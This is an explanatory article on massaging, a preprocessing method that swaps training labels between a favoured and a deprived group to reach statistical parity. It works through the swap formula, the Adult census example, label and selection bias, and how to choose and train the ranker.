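# Massaging: relabelling training data to reach statistical parity

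## The problem massaging was designed to solve

Massaging is a way of preparing the records used to train a computer program that makes decisions about people. It is meant for records of past decisions that favoured one group over another, such as men over women in hiring. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, computer scientists at Eindhoven University of Technology, introduced it in 2009. Massaging changes the recorded outcomes of a few selected people until both groups have the same share of good outcomes. The program then learns from the altered records.

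Altering records on purpose needs a justification, and the one that Kamiran and Calders offer starts from the way such programs learn.

### How a classifier repeats old decisions

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, here only two. To build one, an engineer collects records of past cases, each with some attributes of a person (age, education, the job in question) and a label, which is the outcome of the case. The positive label is the outcome that is good for the person, such as a job offer or a loan. A learning algorithm then looks for a rule that uses the attributes to reproduce as many of the recorded labels as possible. A decision tree, for example, splits the records by one attribute after another until the cases in each branch mostly share a label. A new applicant gets the label of the branch they fall into. The rule is usually judged by its accuracy, which is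 the share of cases kept out of training for which it gives the recorded label.

This procedure cannot distinguish a good reason for a label from a bad one. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2012) describes an employment bureau that wants to automate part of its matching of candidates to jobs, and that counts a match as successful if the company hired the candidate. If the companies favoured white men for board positions, a rule that does the same will fit the records better than one that does not, and a competent learning algorithm will find it.

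In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) illustrate how strong the effect can be, using 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and the scores that admissions officers gave them on a scale from 4 to 20. They treated those scores as correct, then added points for men and subtracted points for women, and trained models on the altered scores, with no field for gender among the inputs. When the average adjustment reached 2.5 points in each direction, almost no women remained in the top fifth of the models' rankings. The true scores of that top fifth also fell, because weaker men had displaced stronger women.

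### Measuring the gap between two groups

Some vocabulary is needed before going further. The sensitive attribute is the characteristic on which decisions should not depend, such as sex or ethnicity. Kamiran and Calders restrict themselves to one sensitive attribute with two values, which divides the data into a favoured group, with the higher share of positive labels, and a deprived group, with the lower share. (An attribute with more values can fit the scheme if one merges all but one of them, at some cost in detail.)

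They illustrate the definitions with ten invented job applicants.

| Sex | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Native | High school | Board | Yes |
| Man | Native | University | Board | Yes |
| Man | Native | High school | Board | Yes |
| Man | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | Yes |
| Man | Non-native | University | Healthcare | No |
| Woman | Non-native | University | Education | No |
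| Woman | Native | High school | Education | No |
| Woman | Native | None | Healthcare | Yes |
| Woman | Non-native | University | Education | No |
| Woman | Native | High school | Board | Yes |

Four of the five men got the job, and two of the five women. The parity difference is the favoured group's share of positive labels minus the deprived group's:

parity difference = P(positive | favoured) − P(positive | deprived) = 4/5 − 2/5 = 40 percentage points

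Statistical parity holds when this difference is zero. Some papers subtract in the opposite order, which only reverses the sign. Kamiran and Calders call the difference "discrimination", a loaded name because a gap between two groups can have other causes.

One could also compare the groups by a ratio (the women in the table succeed at half the men's rate) or by a measure from information theory, and Kamiran and Calders acknowledge that there are similar arguments for those. They prefer the difference because its size is easy to interpret and it is the numerator of the standard t test for comparing two groups. The test itself is used to judge whether a gap is likely to be more than chance, but it doesn't measure how severe the gap is.

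The same formula applies to a classifier's decisions, with predictions in place of recorded labels, but the two results may differ. Massaging brings the parity difference of the training labels to zero in the expectation that the difference in the predictions will also move toward zero. One has to check how close it gets.

### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

Deleting the column for sex and leaving everything else alone can widen the disparity, as the ten applicants show. A very simple learner might use only the job type and predict the more common outcome for each type. It would accept board and healthcare applicants and reject education applicants, which matches nine of the ten recorded outcomes. It would also accept all five men but only two of the five women, so the parity difference would grow from 40 to 60 points even though the rule does not use sex.

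Kamiran and Calders found the same thing in real data. They trained decision trees on four unaltered datasets, with and without the sensitive attribute, and measured the parity difference of the predictions.

| Dataset | With the attribute (%) | Without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.09 | 9.32 |
| US census income | 16.48 | 16.65 |
| Communities and Crimes | 40.14 | 38.07 |
| Dutch census 2001 | 34.91 | 17.92 |

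In the US census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, deleting the sex column made the gap very slightly larger. This is less surprising given that the relationship column includes the values "husband" and "wife". In the Dutch census data, where the task is to predict whether someone has a prestigious occupation, deleting the same column cut the gap by about half but still left almost 18 points.

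A model can discriminate without using the sensitive attribute, because other attributes, known as proxies, correlate with it and can stand in for it. Kamiran and Calders call this the redlining effect. Training a second model to predict the sensitive attribute from everything else measures how strong the proxies are. The usual score for such a model is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.93 for sex in the US census income data, 0.98 for ethnicity in Communities and Crimes, and 0.79 for age in German credit.

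They also show that a model without the sensitive attribute can still learn a bias against a group from wrong labels, provided the other columns predict who belongs to it. They took women in the census data who had a positive label, changed a fraction of those labels to negative in the training set, and trained models that had no access to sex. They then compared the shares of truly positive men and women that each model classified as positive. The men's share was 8 points higher with the labels intact, 21 points higher after a fifth of the women's positive labels were changed, and 55 points higher after all of them were. On an employment dataset with weaker proxies for ethnicity (an AUC of 0.68), the corresponding gap rose only from 5 points to 9, even with every positive label in the deprived group reversed.

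As a baseline, Kamiran and Calders tried deleting proxies along with the sensitive attribute, removing the most correlated attributes one after another. This narrowed the gap but also reduced accuracy, and nearly all of their own methods gave a better trade-off between the two. Proxies are harder to remove from free text. Isley and colleagues could predict applicants' gender from numerical summaries of the application documents with an AUC of 0.996. After they neutralised names, pronouns, titles and other explicit signs of gender, a model could still predict it with an AUC of 0.813.

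Deleting the sensitive attribute may also not be enough to comply with the law. Kamiran and Calders point to the Australian Sex Discrimination Act of 1984, which covers treating someone less favourably because of their sex or because of a characteristic that people of their sex generally have.

### Where massaging intervenes, and where it came from

If the engineer cannot simply hide the attribute, he or she has to change the training data, the training procedure or the predictions of the finished model. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, surveyed 341 publications and found 123 with methods that change the data, 212 with methods that change the procedure and 56 with methods that change the predictions (some combine types). A typical change to the training procedure adds a penalty for unequal treatment to the quantity that the algorithm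 minimises. A typical change to the predictions sets a different cut-off score for each group.

Massaging is one of the methods that act on the training data. Hort and colleagues class it as relabelling because it changes outcome labels and leaves people's other attributes alone. Reweighing, a related method that Calders, Kamiran and Mykola Pechenizkiy also proposed in 2009, keeps every label and gives some records more weight than others.

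Because massaging changes the training data, any learning algorithm can be used afterwards. Kamiran and Calders compared their own method with two others, one of which worked only with decision trees and the other only with Naive Bayes models. However, massaging does not directly control the final decisions. Kamiran and Calders say only that a classifier trained on data without a gap is "likely" to make predictions with a smaller gap, and they rely on experiments to support this.

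*Classifying without discriminating* (2009), a conference paper, first described the method. It promises "the least intrusive modifications" that would make a dataset unbiased, and tests them on credit approval data. The method moves some positive labels from the favoured group to the deprived group. It selects the people whose labels change using a ranker, an auxiliary model that scores how likely each person is to be positive. In the 2009 paper, both the ranker and the final classifier, which makes the decisions afterwards, were Naive Bayes models. These estimate the probability of a label by treating the attributes as independent of one another once the label is known. The 2012 paper allowed any ranker to be used with any final classifier. Its main experiments pair two rankers, Naive Bayes and a nearest-neighbour model, with five final classifiers.

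### Three assumptions behind the method

The 2012 paper is open about what it takes for granted, and calls its three assumptions strong.

The problem as posed is still to find the most accurate classifier among those with no parity difference. This is an odd aim if one believes the labels are biased. A model that corrects an unjust rejection is marked wrong, because the recorded label is "rejected". Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on accuracy is "debatable" in that situation, but argue that any other measure would require a guess about which labels are wrong, and would favour whichever method made the same guess. They add a case in which accuracy is clearly the right aim. A bank may find that ethnicity predicts whether people repay their loans, because it correlates with something the bank cannot observe, such as whether a borrower's family would help after a job loss. The labels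 there are correct, but the law still forbids the bank to use ethnicity as a stand-in. Their argument for accuracy seems reasonable for comparing methods, but it is a weaker reason to trust the accuracy figures, which in the employment bureau's case measure agreement with the decisions suspected of bias.

Ideally, the classifier should also make decisions without using the sensitive attribute. Massaging requires each person's group membership to prepare the training data, but the finished model can make decisions without it. Separate cut-off scores for men and women would require the attribute for each decision. Kamiran and Calders worry that such open compensation amounts to reverse discrimination, for which a decision-maker may be legally accountable, and they find it contradictory to use an attribute in order to make decisions independent of it.

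Finally, the total share of positive decisions should stay about what it was in the data, for example because a bank has a limited number of loans to give or a university has a limited number of places. Massaging therefore makes swaps, removing a positive label from one member of the favoured group for each member of the deprived group who gains one. Taking away anyone's positive label is harder to justify where nothing is scarce, as with a warning or a diagnosis.

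### Wrong labels and wrong samples

Two different faults in the data can produce the same parity difference, so measuring the difference is not enough to identify its cause. Label bias means that some people in a representative sample have the wrong labels. Selection bias means that the labels are correct but the sample does not represent the population.

A standard example of label bias comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The bias came from the label rather than the selection of patients. The program used predicted cost of care as a measure of illness, but less money goes to Black patients with the same needs because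 they have worse access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) illustrates selection bias with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax administration used a model to select benefit recipients for audits, and it falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay what they had received. People without Dutch nationality suffered disproportionately. According to Favier and colleagues, the model's training data came from a register of fraud signals, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, which relied heavily on tips from citizens. They think it plausible that people reported foreigners more readily than Dutch nationals who had done the same thing. Even if every case of fraud in such a register were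 genuine, the register would exaggerate how common fraud is among foreigners, because more of the Dutch offenders would be missing from it.

The real register was probably messier than this. The Dutch data protection authority investigated it and dates its use to November 2013 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021). An employee of the tax administration's small-business branch said that staff disbelieved nine out of ten tips of the "my neighbour has a big car" sort, but entered them anyway to record that a tip had come in (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2023). The results of any later investigation were not added to the register, so a suspicion stayed there even after it had proved unfounded. An unfounded suspicion is a wrong label, and if false tips were more often about foreigners, it is also label bias. The practice belonged to the small-business branch, so it does not explain what happened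 to the parents. But it does mean that one register could have both faults, and the difference is crucial for massaging because changing a label may either correct a false suspicion or falsify a true record.

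## How many labels to change, and the swap step by step

Massaging follows the same steps whether the problem is in the labels or the sample. Kamiran and Calders describe it as two algorithms with six steps in total.

1. Measure the parity difference in the training data.
2. Train the ranker on the same data, and use it to score each person's chance of a positive label.
3. Draw up two lists. The promotion candidates are the members of the deprived group with a negative label, from the highest score down. The demotion candidates are the members of the favoured group with a positive label, from the lowest score up.
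4. Calculate M, the number of pairs to swap.
5. Give a positive label to the first M promotion candidates and a negative label to the first M demotion candidates.
6. Train the final classifier on the altered data.

Everyone outside the two lists keeps their original label. If the records favoured men in hiring, for example, every woman who was hired and every man who was rejected keeps that label.

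The lists are ordered to protect accuracy. The order doesn't affect parity, since relabelling any M people from each list would close the gap equally well. Hilde Weerts's course text *Pre-processing Algorithms* explains that giving a positive label to someone with an extremely low score will almost certainly make the classifier worse, while a person who could plausibly have gone either way can get "the benefit of the doubt". *Preprocessing*, a manual page for the current Python package scikit-fair, describes a version of the same scheme that sorts the demotion candidates by their probability of a negative label. This produces the same order as using the probability of a positive label, because the two add up to one.

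### The formula for M

Let d be the number of people in the deprived group, f the number in the favoured group, and n the total, so that n = d + f. Write d⁺ and f⁺ for the number of positive labels in each group. The parity difference before any change, Δ, is then

Δ = f⁺/f − d⁺/d

Each swap removes one positive label from the favoured group and adds one to the deprived group. After M swaps the parity difference is

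(f⁺ − M)/f − (d⁺ + M)/d = Δ − M × (1/f + 1/d) = Δ − M × n/(d × f)

The last step puts the two fractions over a common denominator and replaces d + f with n. Every swap therefore narrows the difference by the same amount, n/(d × f), no matter who is in the pair. Setting the result to zero gives

M = Δ × d × f / n

or the parity difference times the size of the deprived group times the size of the favoured group, divided by the total. The scores do not appear in the formula, so the ranker affects who changes label but not how many people do. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021), a survey that repeats the derivation, calls the two groups the minority and the majority. That is a little misleading, because the deprived group can be the larger one and the formula works just as well.

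M is rarely a whole number. Kamiran and Calders round it up and note that this makes the difference slightly negative, so the group that was behind ends up slightly ahead. How far ahead depends on the size of the dataset. Weerts gives an example with six citizens, five of them with positive labels, and four noncitizens, one of them with a positive label. The parity difference is 58 points and M is 1.4, which she rounds up to 2. After two swaps, three of the six citizens and three of the four noncitizens have positive labels, so the noncitizens lead by 25 points. A single swap would have left the citizens ahead by 17 points, which is closer to parity.

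With so few people, each swap changes the gap by almost 42 points, and rounding to the nearest whole number would be the better rule if the aim is to leave the smallest gap. In a dataset with tens of thousands of records, the choice of rounding rule makes no practical difference.

### The ten job applicants

Kamiran and Calders's ten invented applicants have a parity difference of 40 points, with five people in each group, so

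M = 0.40 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1

One woman gains a positive label and one man loses his. Kamiran and Calders choose them by scoring all ten applicants with a Naive Bayes ranker. Three women are promotion candidates and four men are demotion candidates.

| Candidate for | Sex | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Score (%) | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Woman | Native | High school | Education | 40 | Hired |
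| Promotion | Woman | Non-native | University | Education | 2 | Not hired |
| Promotion | Woman | Non-native | University | Education | 2 | Not hired |
| Demotion | Man | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | 69 | Not hired |
| Demotion | Man | Native | University | Board | 89 | Hired |
| Demotion | Man | Native | High school | Board | 98 | Hired |
| Demotion | Man | Native | High school | Board | 98 | Hired |

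The label of the woman with a score of 40% changes to positive, and the label of the man with a score of 69% changes to negative. Three of the five men and three of the five women now have positive labels, and the total is still six out of ten.

The method never compares the two people in a pair. Here the man who loses his positive label had a considerably higher score than the woman who gains one, so one cannot defend the swap by saying that she ranked higher. The scores don't show that the swap wronged him either, because they come from a model trained on the labels suspected of bias.

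The swap also widens the gap between native and non-native applicants, because the woman who gains a positive label is native and the man who loses his is not. Before the swap, five of the six native applicants and one of the four non-native applicants had positive labels, a difference of 58 percentage points. Afterwards, all six native applicants have positive labels and none of the non-native applicants do. A classifier that used only ethnicity could reproduce all ten altered labels and still achieve exact statistical parity between men and women. Ten invented applicants can't show how often this happens in practice, but they do show that parity on one attribute doesn't limit the gap on another, so it is worth measuring the other gaps before and after the swap.

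### The census data

The US census income data give a better idea of the scale of the intervention. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), the records come from the 1994 census database and cover people over 16 with some weekly working hours. Kamiran and Calders count 16,192 women and 32,650 men, 48,842 people in all, with a parity difference of 19.45 points. Therefore

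M = 0.1945 × 16,192 × 32,650 / 48,842 ≈ 2,105.3

which rounds up to 2,106 pairs. Massaging the whole dataset would change 4,212 labels, or 8.6% of them. (In an experiment one massages only the training portion. Kamiran and Calders trained on nine tenths of the data at a time, which would mean about 1,895 pairs in each round.)

Changing 8.6% of the labels has a large effect on the positive group, which is a small part of the data. The University of Toronto's documentation page, *The Adult dataset*, gives the share of positive labels among all records as 23.93%. Combined with the parity difference, this implies that about 1,770 women and 9,920 men originally had positive labels. The swap removes the label from roughly one in five of those men and raises the number of women with one to about 3,880, more than half of them newly labelled. A learning algorithm will therefore learn what high-earning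 women have in common mostly from women whom the ranker selected. Since the labels in this dataset record people's income brackets, the altered data are wrong about 4,212 people.

### Why fewer changes would not be enough

Kamiran and Calders prove that no smaller set of changes would reach parity if the total number of positive labels has to stay the same. They present the result as a theorem about accuracy. Imagine a classifier that reproduces every recorded label, and ask how many of its answers must change to lower the parity difference by a given amount. With the total fixed, the smallest possible share is

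share of labels changed = 2 × (d/n) × (f/n) × reduction in the parity difference

For a reduction all the way to zero, this equals 2M/n, which is exactly what the swap changes.

Their proof shows that one can improve any solution that contains other kinds of change. Counting gives the same result. Suppose the deprived group gains a net k positive labels. The total is fixed, so the favoured group must lose a net k, and the parity difference falls by k × n/(d × f). It reaches zero only when k equals M. A net gain of M labels takes at least M changes in the deprived group, and a net loss of M takes at least M in the favoured group, so the minimum is 2M. Taking a positive label from a woman or giving one to a man would require another change to cancel it.

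The number of swaps is proportional to the parity difference. In the census data, removing each point of difference takes about 108 pairs, and closing only half the gap would take half the swaps. The share of labels that change can never exceed half the parity difference (apart from rounding), because the product of the two groups' shares in the formula is at most a quarter, which it reaches when the groups are equal in size. The ten applicants are at that limit, with a 40-point difference and two labels out of ten changed.

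The theorem means that a final classifier that learned the altered census labels perfectly would disagree with 8.6% of the original ones. No real classifier starts from perfect accuracy, and Kamiran and Calders also calculate the expected loss of accuracy from changing some of an imperfect classifier's predictions at random within each group. Some of those changes correct mistakes, so the expected loss is multiplied by 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0.7 for a classifier that is right 85% of the time. This would reduce the census figure to about 6%. The ranker chooses borderline cases instead of random ones, which should reduce the loss further.

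Parity can be reached with fewer changes if the total number of positive labels doesn't have to stay fixed. The fewest changes are needed when only the smaller group is relabelled, because each change has the most effect on that group's share of positive labels. The number of changes is then the parity difference times the size of the smaller group. In the census data, this would mean giving positive labels to 3,150 women and taking none from men. This would change 6.4% of the labels instead of 8.6%, but the share of people with a positive label would rise from 23.9% to 30.4%. A bank with a fixed loan budget could not accept such a rise, but an organisation without a quota might well prefer this option, since nobody loses a positive label. Relabelling only the smaller group looks much less attractive when the deprived group is the larger one, because it then takes positive labels away from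 the favoured group and gives none to anybody.

### How far each group moves

The deprived group gains M positive labels among d people, and the favoured group loses M among f people. Substituting the formula for M gives the change in each group's share of positive labels:

rise in the deprived group = M/d = Δ × f/n

fall in the favoured group = M/f = Δ × d/n

Each group's rate of positive labels moves by the parity difference times the other group's share of the data, so the smaller group's rate moves further. The swaps make the two rates equal without changing the total number of positive labels, so both groups end at the overall rate, apart from rounding.

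The census figures are consistent with this. Women are about a third of the data, so their share of positive labels rises by two thirds of the parity difference, or 13.0 points, while the men's share falls by just under 6.5 points. *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) lists starting values of 10.9 for women, 30.4 for men and 23.9 for everyone. (The column is headed "annual income (K$)", apparently by mistake, since the numbers match the percentages of people with a positive label.) Adding 13.0 to the women's figure and subtracting just under 6.5 from the men's gives 23.9 for both.

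Neither list can run out. Relabelling every promotion candidate would take the deprived group to 100%, and relabelling every demotion candidate would take the favoured group to zero, but both groups only have to reach the overall share. Rounding up cannot require more people than a list holds, because the length of a list is a whole number, so a list with at least 1.4 people has at least 2. In the census data, the swap needs 2,106 people from each list, and there are about 14,400 promotion candidates and 9,900 demotion candidates.

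The guarantee applies only to the M in the formula. Empulse's *Bias Mitigation*, the manual page of another Python package, describes an implementation that aims for statistical parity by default but lets users supply their own rule for how many labels to change. In its example, the number is a tenth of the size of the group to be promoted. Such a rule does not depend on the parity difference or the length of the lists, so it may change too few labels to reach parity, change too many, or require more candidates than there are.

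The effect of group size is easiest to see when the groups are very unequal in size. *No evaluation without fair representation* (Legast, Calders and Fouss, 2025) uses the records of two online courses at the Open University. Men are 81.7% of the 7,040 students in a science and technology course, and 11.6% of the 7,632 students in a social science course. In both courses, the men's pass rate is about 2.5 percentage points lower than the women's. If the difference were instead 20 points in each course, with men still the deprived group, massaging would have the following effects.

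| Course | Men's share of students (%) | Pairs to swap (about) | Rise in men's pass rate (points) | Fall in women's pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 81.7 | 211 | 3.7 | 16.3 |
| Social science | 11.6 | 157 | 17.7 | 2.3 |

In the science course, which is roughly 82% men and 18% women, the women's pass rate changes much more than the men's. If the overall pass rate stayed at 48%, about a quarter of the women who had passed would have their label changed to a fail. In the social science course, the women's pass rate would hardly change. The deprived group and the size of the gap are the same in both courses, and the cause of the gap doesn't affect the calculation. If the gap arose because examiners had wrongly failed some of the men, the right repair in either course would be to raise the men's pass rate by 20 points and leave the women's unchanged.

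Žliobaitė and colleagues use a different target, the plain average of the two groups' rates, for a variant of massaging that works within subgroups of the data. Each group's rate moves by half the difference, whatever the group's size. They reason that a biased decision-maker raises men's scores and lowers women's by the same amount, and that this changes the outcome for about the same fraction of each group, those close to the threshold. Applied to the census data as a whole, their target would require about 1,575 promotions and 3,175 demotions and would lower the overall share of positive labels from 23.9% to about 20.7%. They think a fixed total is more reasonable for scholarships or university places, where applicants compete at the same time for a set number, and a fixed threshold is more reasonable for credit, where applicants come one at a time and anyone who qualifies can have a loan.

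## Choosing and training the ranker

The ranker only has to put the right people in the first M places on each list, where M is the number of pairs to swap. The order within those M places or among the rest does not affect which labels change.

The ranker's scores don't have to be calibrated. Scores are calibrated if about 70% of the people scored at 70% have a positive label, and likewise for every other score. Massaging uses only the order within each list, so halving every woman's score, for example, would select the same women. This suits Naive Bayes, which counts overlapping evidence more than once and so tends to give scores too close to 0 or 100%.

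Accuracy is a poor measure of a ranker. A ranker that gave everyone in the census data the same low score would be about 76% accurate but would produce no order. The AUC is more useful if it is calculated within each group. For women, it is the probability that a random woman with a positive label scores higher than a random woman with a negative one. An AUC for the whole dataset can also rise when the ranker places men above women, which is irrelevant because men and women are ranked in separate lists. Even the AUC within a group is indirect evidence, because all promotion candidates have the same recorded label and the data therefore cannot be used to check their order.

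### What "borderline" means

Kamiran and Calders recommend starting the relabelling at the decision boundary, the score at which a classifier switches from a negative to a positive prediction (usually 50%). They first consider changing the predictions of a finished classifier. Changing the least certain predictions lowers accuracy only a little, because many of them are wrong and some of the changes will correct them. Shrinking the parity difference further requires changing more certain predictions, so each further point lowers accuracy more. They tested this on the census data with a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour model and Naive Bayes, using separate cut-off scores for men and women. All three did considerably better than with random changes.

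They then apply the same reasoning to training labels, and say that massaging relabels the people closest to the boundary first. Hort and colleagues describe it the same way. But the algorithm sorts the promotion candidates from the highest score down, so a woman with a negative label and a score of 95% is relabelled before one with a score of 52%, although the second is closer to the boundary. A score of 95% means that, according to the ranker, nearly everyone like her has a positive label and her own is an anomaly. The algorithm therefore changes the labels that conflict most with the ranker's scores first, and reaches the uncertain cases only when those have run out.

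The two descriptions agree if every promotion candidate scores below the boundary and every demotion candidate scores above it. This is true of the ten job applicants, where the two people whose labels changed had scores of 40% and 69%, so the example doesn't show the difference.

The pseudocode for the variant by Žliobaitė and colleagues could easily mislead a programmer, because it says to relabel the women "closest to the decision boundary". Taken literally, as the distance from 50%, this would pass over the woman at 95% in favour of one at 45%. That would also work against the aim of protecting accuracy, since a good classifier would probably give the first woman a positive prediction whatever her own label was. *FAIRLABEL* (2023) presents a related method that changes a negative label in the deprived group only when a model predicts a positive one. The user can tune the threshold for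 that prediction on separate data until the two groups have similar shares of positive labels. The scale of the scores matters more in this method because it needs a threshold as well as an order.

A second argument for relabelling near the boundary is that the wrong labels may be there. In the model of discrimination that Žliobaitė and colleagues use, a fixed penalty on women's scores changes the outcome only for women whose merit was just sufficient. These women have the most merit among those rejected, so sorting from the top down would find them first, provided that the ranker's order reflects merit.

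### Learning from the labels that need correcting

An objection to that proviso is that the ranker learns from the same labels that massaging is supposed to correct. If those labels are biased against women, the ranker will be too, and it is unclear how it could identify which women should have received a better label.

The ranker will indeed give women scores that are too low, but massaging only compares women with other women. What matters is whether the bias changes their order, and a result by Favier and colleagues shows when it does not. They define label bias as errors whose probability depends only on a person's true label and group. Suppose that a share u of the women who deserve a positive label receive a negative one, and a share v of those who deserve a negative label receive a positive one. If p is the fair probability of a positive label for women with certain attributes, then

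recorded probability = (1 − u) × p + v × (1 − p) = v + (1 − u − v) × p

Since u and v are the same for all women, the recorded probability rises linearly with the fair one, as long as u and v add up to less than 1. If 40% of deserved positive labels are lost and nobody gains an undeserved one, women with fair probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20% have recorded probabilities of 54%, 30% and 12%. These are all too low but still in the correct order. The bias makes that order harder to learn from a limited number of records, because it shrinks the gap between the first two women from 40 points to 24.

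The same kind of error also allows a fair comparison between rankers. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) reports a simulation with 100 scoring functions of varying quality and a constant rate of wrong labels. The AUC calculated from the noisy labels put the functions in the same order as the AUC calculated from the correct ones. An engineer who calculates the AUC separately for each group can therefore use biased records to choose a ranker, if the errors are of this simple kind.

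The guarantee fails when the errors also depend on other attributes. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) derive the same formula with error rates that vary from one kind of person to another, and note that the order may then change. The employment bureau described by Kamiran and Calders is an example, because the companies' bias concerned board positions. Suppose that 80% of the women applying for board jobs and 50% of those applying for education jobs deserve to be hired, and that companies wrongly reject half of the deserving board applicants but treat the education applicants fairly. The recorded probabilities are then 40% for board jobs and 50% for education jobs. On the promotion list, the ranker will put the rejected education applicants, whose labels are all correct, ahead of the women who suffered discrimination.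 Massaging may then reach parity without correcting any wrong labels. Favier and colleagues warn that changing the wrong people's labels can take the data further from the fair world.

Some errors that depend on attributes do not change the order. Menon and colleagues prove that the order stays the same if errors are most common where the fair probability is near 50% and become rarer towards either end, subject to a further condition on how the two error rates differ. When the only errors are lost positive labels, that condition rules out a loss rate that rises with the fair probability. For example, if women with a fair probability of 90% lose half of their positive labels and women with a fair probability of 60% lose a tenth, the recorded probabilities are 45% and 54%, so the stronger women rank lower.

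In favourable conditions, a model can learn a lot from bad labels. Menon and colleagues trained models to distinguish handwritten sixes from sevens after changing some of the training labels, mostly those of ambiguous digits. With 30% of the labels wrong, an ordinary linear model still classified 94.5% of the test digits correctly. With 45% wrong, its accuracy fell to 68.7%, while a method better suited to such errors reached 80.9%. But they had removed digits that a linear rule could not separate clearly, and the errors were equally likely in both directions, conditions that hiring records are unlikely to meet.

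The attributes may be biased as well as the labels. Favier and colleagues assume that label bias leaves everything else about a person unchanged, but a personnel file might contain performance ratings by the same managers who made the biased decisions. If all managers rated every woman one point too low, the order among the women could stay the same. If only some managers did so, the women who worked for them would move down the promotion list for reasons unrelated to merit. The ranker could not detect this from the records, because the ratings and the outcomes would agree.

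So the objection holds in many realistic cases, but not in all. A constant error rate is harder to believe when the parity difference is much larger for some kinds of job or some offices than for others. This doesn't prove that the error rates vary, since there may be legitimate reasons for the pattern.

### The model and its inputs

Besides Naive Bayes and the nearest-neighbour model, which bases a person's score on the labels of the seven most similar records, Kamiran and Calders tried "a large variety" of other rankers. The final classifier had similar accuracy and parity difference whichever ranker they used. But two rankers could relabel quite different people and still lead to similar figures, so the comparison gives little reason to think that the choice of ranker doesn't matter to the people concerned.

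Descriptions of massaging differ on whether the ranker should use the sensitive attribute as an input. In their 2012 pseudocode, Kamiran and Calders train the ranker on the full dataset, including the sensitive attribute. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave it out and then rank men and women separately. *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal, 2024) describes the original method as using a ranker without sensitive attributes, which does not match the 2012 pseudocode.

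With Naive Bayes, whether the ranker uses sex as an attribute makes no difference to whose labels change. The model multiplies a person's odds of a positive label by one factor for each attribute, and the factor for sex is the same for every woman. Removing it changes all the women's scores but not their order.

With other models, leaving the attribute out can make a difference, and may do more harm than including it. For example, suppose men and women have the same fair probability of a positive label within each of two profiles, A and B. Women lose half of the positive labels they deserve, while men's labels are all correct.

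| | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|
| Fair probability (%) | 60 | 50 |
| Recorded probability for women (%) | 30 | 25 |
| Recorded probability for men (%) | 60 | 50 |
| Women's share of people with this profile (%) | 80 | 20 |
| Recorded probability for both sexes together (%) | 36 | 45 |

A ranker that uses sex as a feature can learn the women's figures and will correctly place women with profile A first, while a ranker without it can learn only the last row and will place women with profile B first. Profile A looks worse to the second ranker because most people who have it are women, and many of their labels are wrong. Ranking the women separately afterwards does not help, because the scores are already based on both groups combined.

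This is a reason to include the sensitive attribute or to train a separate ranker for each group. Separate rankers each have less data to learn from. In the census data, the ranker for women would have only about 1,770 positive examples, so a joint model with sex as an input may well rank the women better. Neither option gives the final classifier access to the sensitive attribute.

### Memorised labels and tied scores

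Scoring the ranker's own training data, as Kamiran and Calders do, is risky with a model flexible enough to memorise the labels.

A 1-nearest-neighbour ranker is the extreme case because it gives each person the label of the most similar record, which in its own training data is that person's own record. Every promotion candidate therefore scores 0% and every demotion candidate scores 100%. All the candidates on each list are tied, and the software will probably leave them in file order. With the ten job applicants, this would give a positive label to a non-native woman who applied for an education job and remove the positive label from a native man who applied for a board job. Naive Bayes had scored them at 2% and 98%, which put them joint last on their lists. The swap would still produce exact parity, so checking the parity difference would not reveal the problem.

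The same ranker works well if it ignores each applicant's own record when scoring them. Suppose the most similar record is the one that differs on the fewest attributes. The native woman who applied for an education job is then most similar to a native woman who was hired for a board job, so she scores 100%. The other two promotion candidates have identical attributes, and each scores 0% because the other was rejected. Among the men, only the non-native man has a rejected applicant as his nearest neighbour. The ranker therefore selects the same two people as Naive Bayes did.

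Ranking people by seven nearest neighbours is safer than using one, because a single neighbour may be the person's own record. If all seven votes count equally, that record adds the same vote for everyone on a list, so the other six votes determine the order. If closer neighbours get more weight, a person's own record can dominate again. Large decision trees can also memorise labels.

The general remedy is to score each person with a model that was not trained on that person's label. One way is to divide the data at random into five parts, train the ranker on four, score the fifth, and repeat until everyone has a score. The scores from all five models go into the same lists, so they need to be on a similar scale. It helps to use the same settings for each model and the same mix of groups and labels in each part.

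Some ties will remain, and Kamiran and Calders give no rule for breaking them. The ties in their example do no harm, because the swap needs only one person from each list, but ties can matter a great deal in larger datasets. A ranker that uses seven neighbours with equal votes can produce only eight different scores. The census data have about 14,400 promotion candidates, so the cut after the first 2,106 will almost certainly fall within a group of tied women. If the file is sorted by region or date, breaking ties by file order will favour women from certain regions or periods. It is better to break ties at random and record the seed, or to use a second ranker with finer scores.

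### Do different rankers choose the same people?

There appears to be no published measurement of how much the choice of ranker or random seed changes who is relabelled, but it is easy to measure on a particular dataset. One can train two or three different rankers, draw up the promotion and demotion lists with each, and compare the lists for every pair of rankers. The overlap is the fraction of the first M people that two rankers have in common, and it should be reported separately for promotions and demotions.

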